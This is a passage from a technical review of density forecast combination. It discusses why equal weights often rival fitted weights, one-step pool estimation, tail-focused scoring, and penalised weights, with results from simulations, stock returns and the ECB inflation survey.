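Researchers have reported similar results for decades, mostly for point forecasts. The forecast combination puzzle is the finding that weights chosen to maximise accuracy often fail to beat equal weights on new data, even on the accuracy measure used to choose them. Wang and colleagues note in their review that an equal-weight combination ranked third for yearly series in the M4 forecasting competition, against far more elaborate methods.

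The evidence for densities is mixed. Cunen and colleagues found no puzzle when they combined weather forecasts of the time until an event, since equal weights did worse than most other combinations in simulations and on real data. In Krüger's US inflation forecasts, weights fitted to the last 16 forecasts had an energy score of 1.76 at a horizon of one year, worse than the 1.70 of equal weights and the 1.67 of the statistical model alone. For the current quarter, the fitted weights did better than equal weights, at 1.10 against 1.19. Neither difference between fitted and equal weights was statistically significant.

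Some explanations for why equal weights can beat fitted weights attribute the result to errors in the fitted weights. Smith and Wallis showed in 2009 that when equal weights are best, fitting the weights raises the mean squared error of a point forecast by roughly the average squared gap between the fitted-weight and equal-weight forecasts. If the fitted weight is 0.7 instead of 0.5 and the members' forecasts are 0.5 apart, the combined forecasts differ by 0.1 and the mean squared error rises by about 0.01. Claeskens and colleagues added in 2016 that because fitted weights are random, they can add bias as well as variance to the combination. If this explanation is right, equal weights should win by small margins when the members are about equally good, and their advantage should shrink as the record grows.

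Researchers usually estimate each model's parameters first and then fit the weights to the resulting forecasts. In *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove that, with this two-step method and a long record, all the leading sampling variability in the pool's accuracy comes from estimating the models, not the weights.

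Errors in the members' parameters typically change the pool's score by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, while the loss from errors in the weights shrinks like $1/T$. The best weights maximise the pool's score, so a small error in them barely lowers it. The forecaster chose the members' parameters to maximise each member's own score, and those values usually don't maximise the pool's. In the earlier example of two forecasters who each see one signal, each does best alone by reporting a variance of 2, but their equal-weight pool scores best if both report about 1.28. At a variance of 2, the pool's score is still falling as the variance rises, so a small error noticeably raises or lowers it.

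The result of Zischke and colleagues is compatible with that of Claeskens and colleagues, although Zischke and colleagues present the two as contradictory. The result about weights applies to long records, and at $T=20$ the loss from fitting the weights can still exceed the gain, as in the three-outcome example.

Their remedy is to estimate the members' parameters and the weights in one step. In the two-signal example, this amounts to the spread adjustment described earlier, which gave a small gain. Zischke and colleagues prove that one-step pools are more accurate in the long run and vary less from sample to sample. They confirm this in simulations with two models and on daily S&P 500 returns from 1988 to 2021, where the advantage persisted when volatility rose.

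One-step fitting requires access to the members' models, which rules out survey forecasts, and the joint problem is generally no longer convex. It also estimates more parameters at once from a short record, a case the long-run theory does not cover.

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that two-step fitting also makes the puzzle hard to test. Two pools of the same members differ so little that the usual tests of accuracy rarely detect the difference. In one simulation, the outcome depended on its previous two values and each member used only one of them. When the best weight was 0.25, a test of the fitted pool against equal weights detected the difference less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000 observations, with half of each sample used for the test. When equal weights were best, the test should have rejected them 5 per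 cent of the time but almost never did.

In the three-outcome example, even a forecaster who already knew the best weight of 0.583 would need about 2,000 outcomes for a 50% chance of showing that it beats equal weights.

Frazier and colleagues also re-examine Geweke and Amisano's S&P 500 pools. They find the puzzle for some types of volatility model, but it disappears when they fit the pools in one step. Their account explains why fitted weights so often fail to beat equal weights by a statistically significant margin, but not why they would clearly lose. Errors in the weights can explain a clear loss if the record is short.

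### When equal weights are best

Krüger gives a sufficient condition for equal weights to be optimal under a kernel score such as the CRPS (Proposition 6.3). All the members must have the same expected score $c$, and the expected distance $d$ between any two of them must be the same. By the disagreement identity, the pool's expected score is then

$$c-d\sum_{i<j}w_iw_j=c-\frac d2\Big(1-\sum_iw_i^2\Big),$$

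which is lowest when the sum of squared weights is smallest, and that happens at equal weights. With two members there is only one distance, so equal expected scores are enough.

With more than two members, equal scores don't guarantee that equal weights are best. Suppose three forecasters score equally well, but two of them always issue identical forecasts. The best pool gives half the weight to the third forecaster and splits the other half between the identical pair in any proportion. Equal weights would count the pair's information twice.

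Krüger considers equal expected scores a reasonable default for surveys. Their histories are often short, participants come and go, and a forecaster who did well in one period may do badly in the next, so there is little evidence for ranking the forecasters. He cites two 2025 papers, one by Elliott and Liao and one by Diebold and co-authors, which argue that the equivalent conditions for point forecasts (unbiased forecasts whose errors have equal variances and equal correlations) are plausible in surveys of US macroeconomic variables.

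Equally accurate means are not enough for density forecasts, because two survey participants with equally accurate means may report very different widths, which would normally give them different CRPS values. The proposition also doesn't cover the log score. If the members are fully interchangeable, however, equal weights are best under the log score too, because the expected score is concave in the weights and doesn't change when members are swapped.

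Krüger's simulation with three signals shows how much a violation matters. The table compares weights fitted to 16 or 125 past forecasts with the earlier results, using average CRPS on new data.

| Design | Best forecaster alone | Fitted weights, 16 | Fitted weights, 125 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good forecasters | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| One about 12% better | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
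| One about 30% better | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.09 |

Krüger concludes that fitted weights outperform equal weights in this study even with few observations. With 16 observations, they do so only in the design where one forecaster is about 30 per cent better. In the other two designs, equal weights did better, by 0.03 and 0.02.

### Tuning the weights to one score

A forecaster who cares about extreme losses can fit a pool with a score that focuses on the tail. *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues, 2020) examines when fitting this way improves the same score on new data.

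Tuning the weights to a particular score matters only if the model is wrong. If the true distribution is among the candidates, optimizing any proper score identifies it in a long record, and optimizing the log score usually gives the least noisy estimate. If it is not, the best candidate depends on the score.

To benefit from a tail-focused score, the model must also be flexible enough to fit the tail better at the expense of other outcomes. Martin and colleagues generated returns with fat tails and fitted a model with thin tails. They evaluated it on the lowest tenth of outcomes with the tail-focused score described earlier, where higher is better. On new data, the model scored −0.520 when fitted by that score and −0.568 when fitted by the log score. When they fixed the model's mean at zero, so that it could not shift towards the tail, the gain almost disappeared (−0.565 against −0.568).

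The pool simulations combine three simple normal models, none of which fully describes the series. They use 1,000 observations to estimate the members, the next 50 to estimate the weights, and 5,000 for testing. The same score is used to fit the members and the weights. When the errors were normal, fitting by the log score gave the best result under all six scores. When the errors were strongly skewed, tuning the pool to the score used for evaluation helped in the tails. For the highest fifth of outcomes, the tuned pool scored −0.347, better than the −0.374 of the pool fitted by the log score.

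Tuning a pool to one tail made it much less accurate over the rest of the distribution. In the skewed design, the pool tuned to the highest tenth of outcomes had an overall log score of −2.32, compared with −1.48 for the pool fitted by the log score.

In all five designs, the pool fitted by CRPS had a worse CRPS on new data than the pool fitted by the log score, for example 0.529 against 0.500 with normal errors. Noisy weights may be part of the reason, since they are estimated from only 50 outcomes. A tail score uses even less information, because on average only five of those outcomes fall in the lowest tenth.

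Martin and colleagues then forecast daily returns on the S&P 500 and on an index of emerging markets from March 2006 to May 2020. The three members are a normal distribution with constant variance, a GARCH model and a stochastic-volatility model with jumps. The table gives the score for the lowest tenth of returns, after fitting by either the log score or that same tail score.

| Forecast | S&P 500, log score | S&P 500, tail score | Emerging markets, log score | Emerging markets, tail score |
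|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | −0.475 | −0.403 | −0.518 | −0.450 |
| GARCH | −0.359 | −0.337 | −0.400 | −0.383 |
| Volatility with jumps | −0.414 | −0.413 | −0.462 | −0.471 |
| Linear pool | −0.366 | −0.348 | −0.410 | −0.392 |

Tuning raised the pool's score by 0.018 for both indices, far less than it raised the crudest model's. Martin and colleagues explain that a pool is more flexible than its members and therefore less wrong, so tuning has less to correct. The pool scored worse than the GARCH model alone in this tail with either way of fitting, although the pool's overall log score was better.

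Such gains are hard to confirm in short records. For the single model fitted to fat-tailed data, a standard test needed more than 1,500 new observations to show that tuning to a tail beats fitting by the log score.

### Constraints and penalties

Regression weights for point forecasts can be negative and need not sum to one. Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2022), in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, explain why weights on densities must be nonnegative and sum to one. A negative weight can make the combined density negative. For example, $1.2\,N(0,1)-0.2\,N(0,4)$ has a total area of one, but its density at 4 is about −0.005. If the weights need not sum to one, the log score has no maximum, because doubling every weight adds $\log 2$ to the score on every occasion.

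The restrictions also stabilise the estimates. They keep every weight between 0 and 1 and tend to set many to exactly zero, much as the lasso does in regression by limiting the total size of the coefficients. This removes members from the pool automatically, but with a short record it may remove useful ones.

Diebold and colleagues add penalties that pull the weights towards equality. The ridge penalty subtracts $\lambda\sum_i(w_i-1/n)^2$ from the total log score, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The entropy penalty adds $\lambda\sum_i\log w_i$ instead. The problem stays convex with either penalty.

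The entropy penalty has the same effect as adding, for each member, $\lambda$ imaginary past outcomes to which only that member gave any density. In the three-outcome example, the weight on A after the first outcome is 1 without the penalty and 0.62 with $\lambda=1$. After all three outcomes, the same penalty moves the weight from 0.583 to 0.52. The entropy penalty keeps every weight above zero, whereas the ridge penalty can still give members zero weight.

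Another method, subset averaging, gives equal weight to each member of a chosen group instead of estimating weights. At each date, the forecaster uses the group whose average has the best record. With 19 members and groups of up to four, there are 5,035 averages to compare.

The simulation has 20 forecasters and 20 past outcomes. Each forecaster sees a noisy signal but ignores the noise when stating the variance. In one design all the signals are equally good, and in the other the noise in half of them has five times the standard deviation. The table gives average log scores on new data.

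| Method | Equal signals | Half the signals poor |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster with the best record | −2.64 | −2.65 |
| Fitted weights, no penalty | −1.31 | −1.29 |
| Fitted weights, ridge penalty | −1.15 | −1.19 |
| Fitted weights, entropy penalty | −1.15 | −1.27 |
| Average of the best ten | −1.18 | −1.18 |
| Equal weights | −1.15 | −1.64 |

Weights fitted without a penalty performed worse than equal weights in the first design and clearly better in the second. The ridge penalty performed well in both, but Diebold and colleagues acknowledge that they chose each penalty's strength with hindsight, so a real forecaster would probably do worse. Averaging the best ten needs no fitted penalty, but the forecaster would still have to know that ten is a good number.

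Their real data are quarterly forecasts of euro-area inflation one year ahead, taken from the European Central Bank's survey from 1999 to 2019. Of 103 participants, they kept the 18 who never missed more than four surveys in a row, and filled the gaps with averages from forecasters with similar records. They added an artificial nineteenth forecaster who always gives equal probability to each of 11 inflation ranges. They estimated the weights from the previous 20 quarters, and the test covers 75 quarters from 2001.

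| Method | Average log score | Average number of members used |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights, no penalty | −1.88 | 3.5 |
| Fitted weights, ridge penalty | −1.86 | 5.0 |
| Fitted weights, entropy penalty | −1.87 | 19 |
| Average of the best four | −1.87 | 4 |
| Average of the best group of up to four | −1.90 | 2.2 |
| Equal weights | −1.98 | 18 |
| Best single forecaster | −2.02 | 1 |
| Median forecaster | −2.17 | 1 |

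All the fitted pools and subset averages beat both equal weights and the best forecaster, so the puzzle did not appear, even with 19 members and 20 past quarters. The penalties improved the score by at most 0.02 over the unpenalised pool, even when their strength was chosen with hindsight. Nearly all of the gain came from fitting non-negative weights that sum to one, without a penalty.

The artificial forecaster may account for part of it. The equal-weight pool covers only the 18 real participants, while the other methods could also draw on the artificial one, which puts far more probability on extreme inflation. From 2008 onwards, the fitted weights mainly moved probability from the centre of the forecast to both tails, which corrected the participants' overconfidence. Before 2008, they mainly moved it from the 1.0 to 1.5 per cent inflation range towards the 1.5 to 2.5 per cent range, which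 corrected a downward bias that many participants shared.
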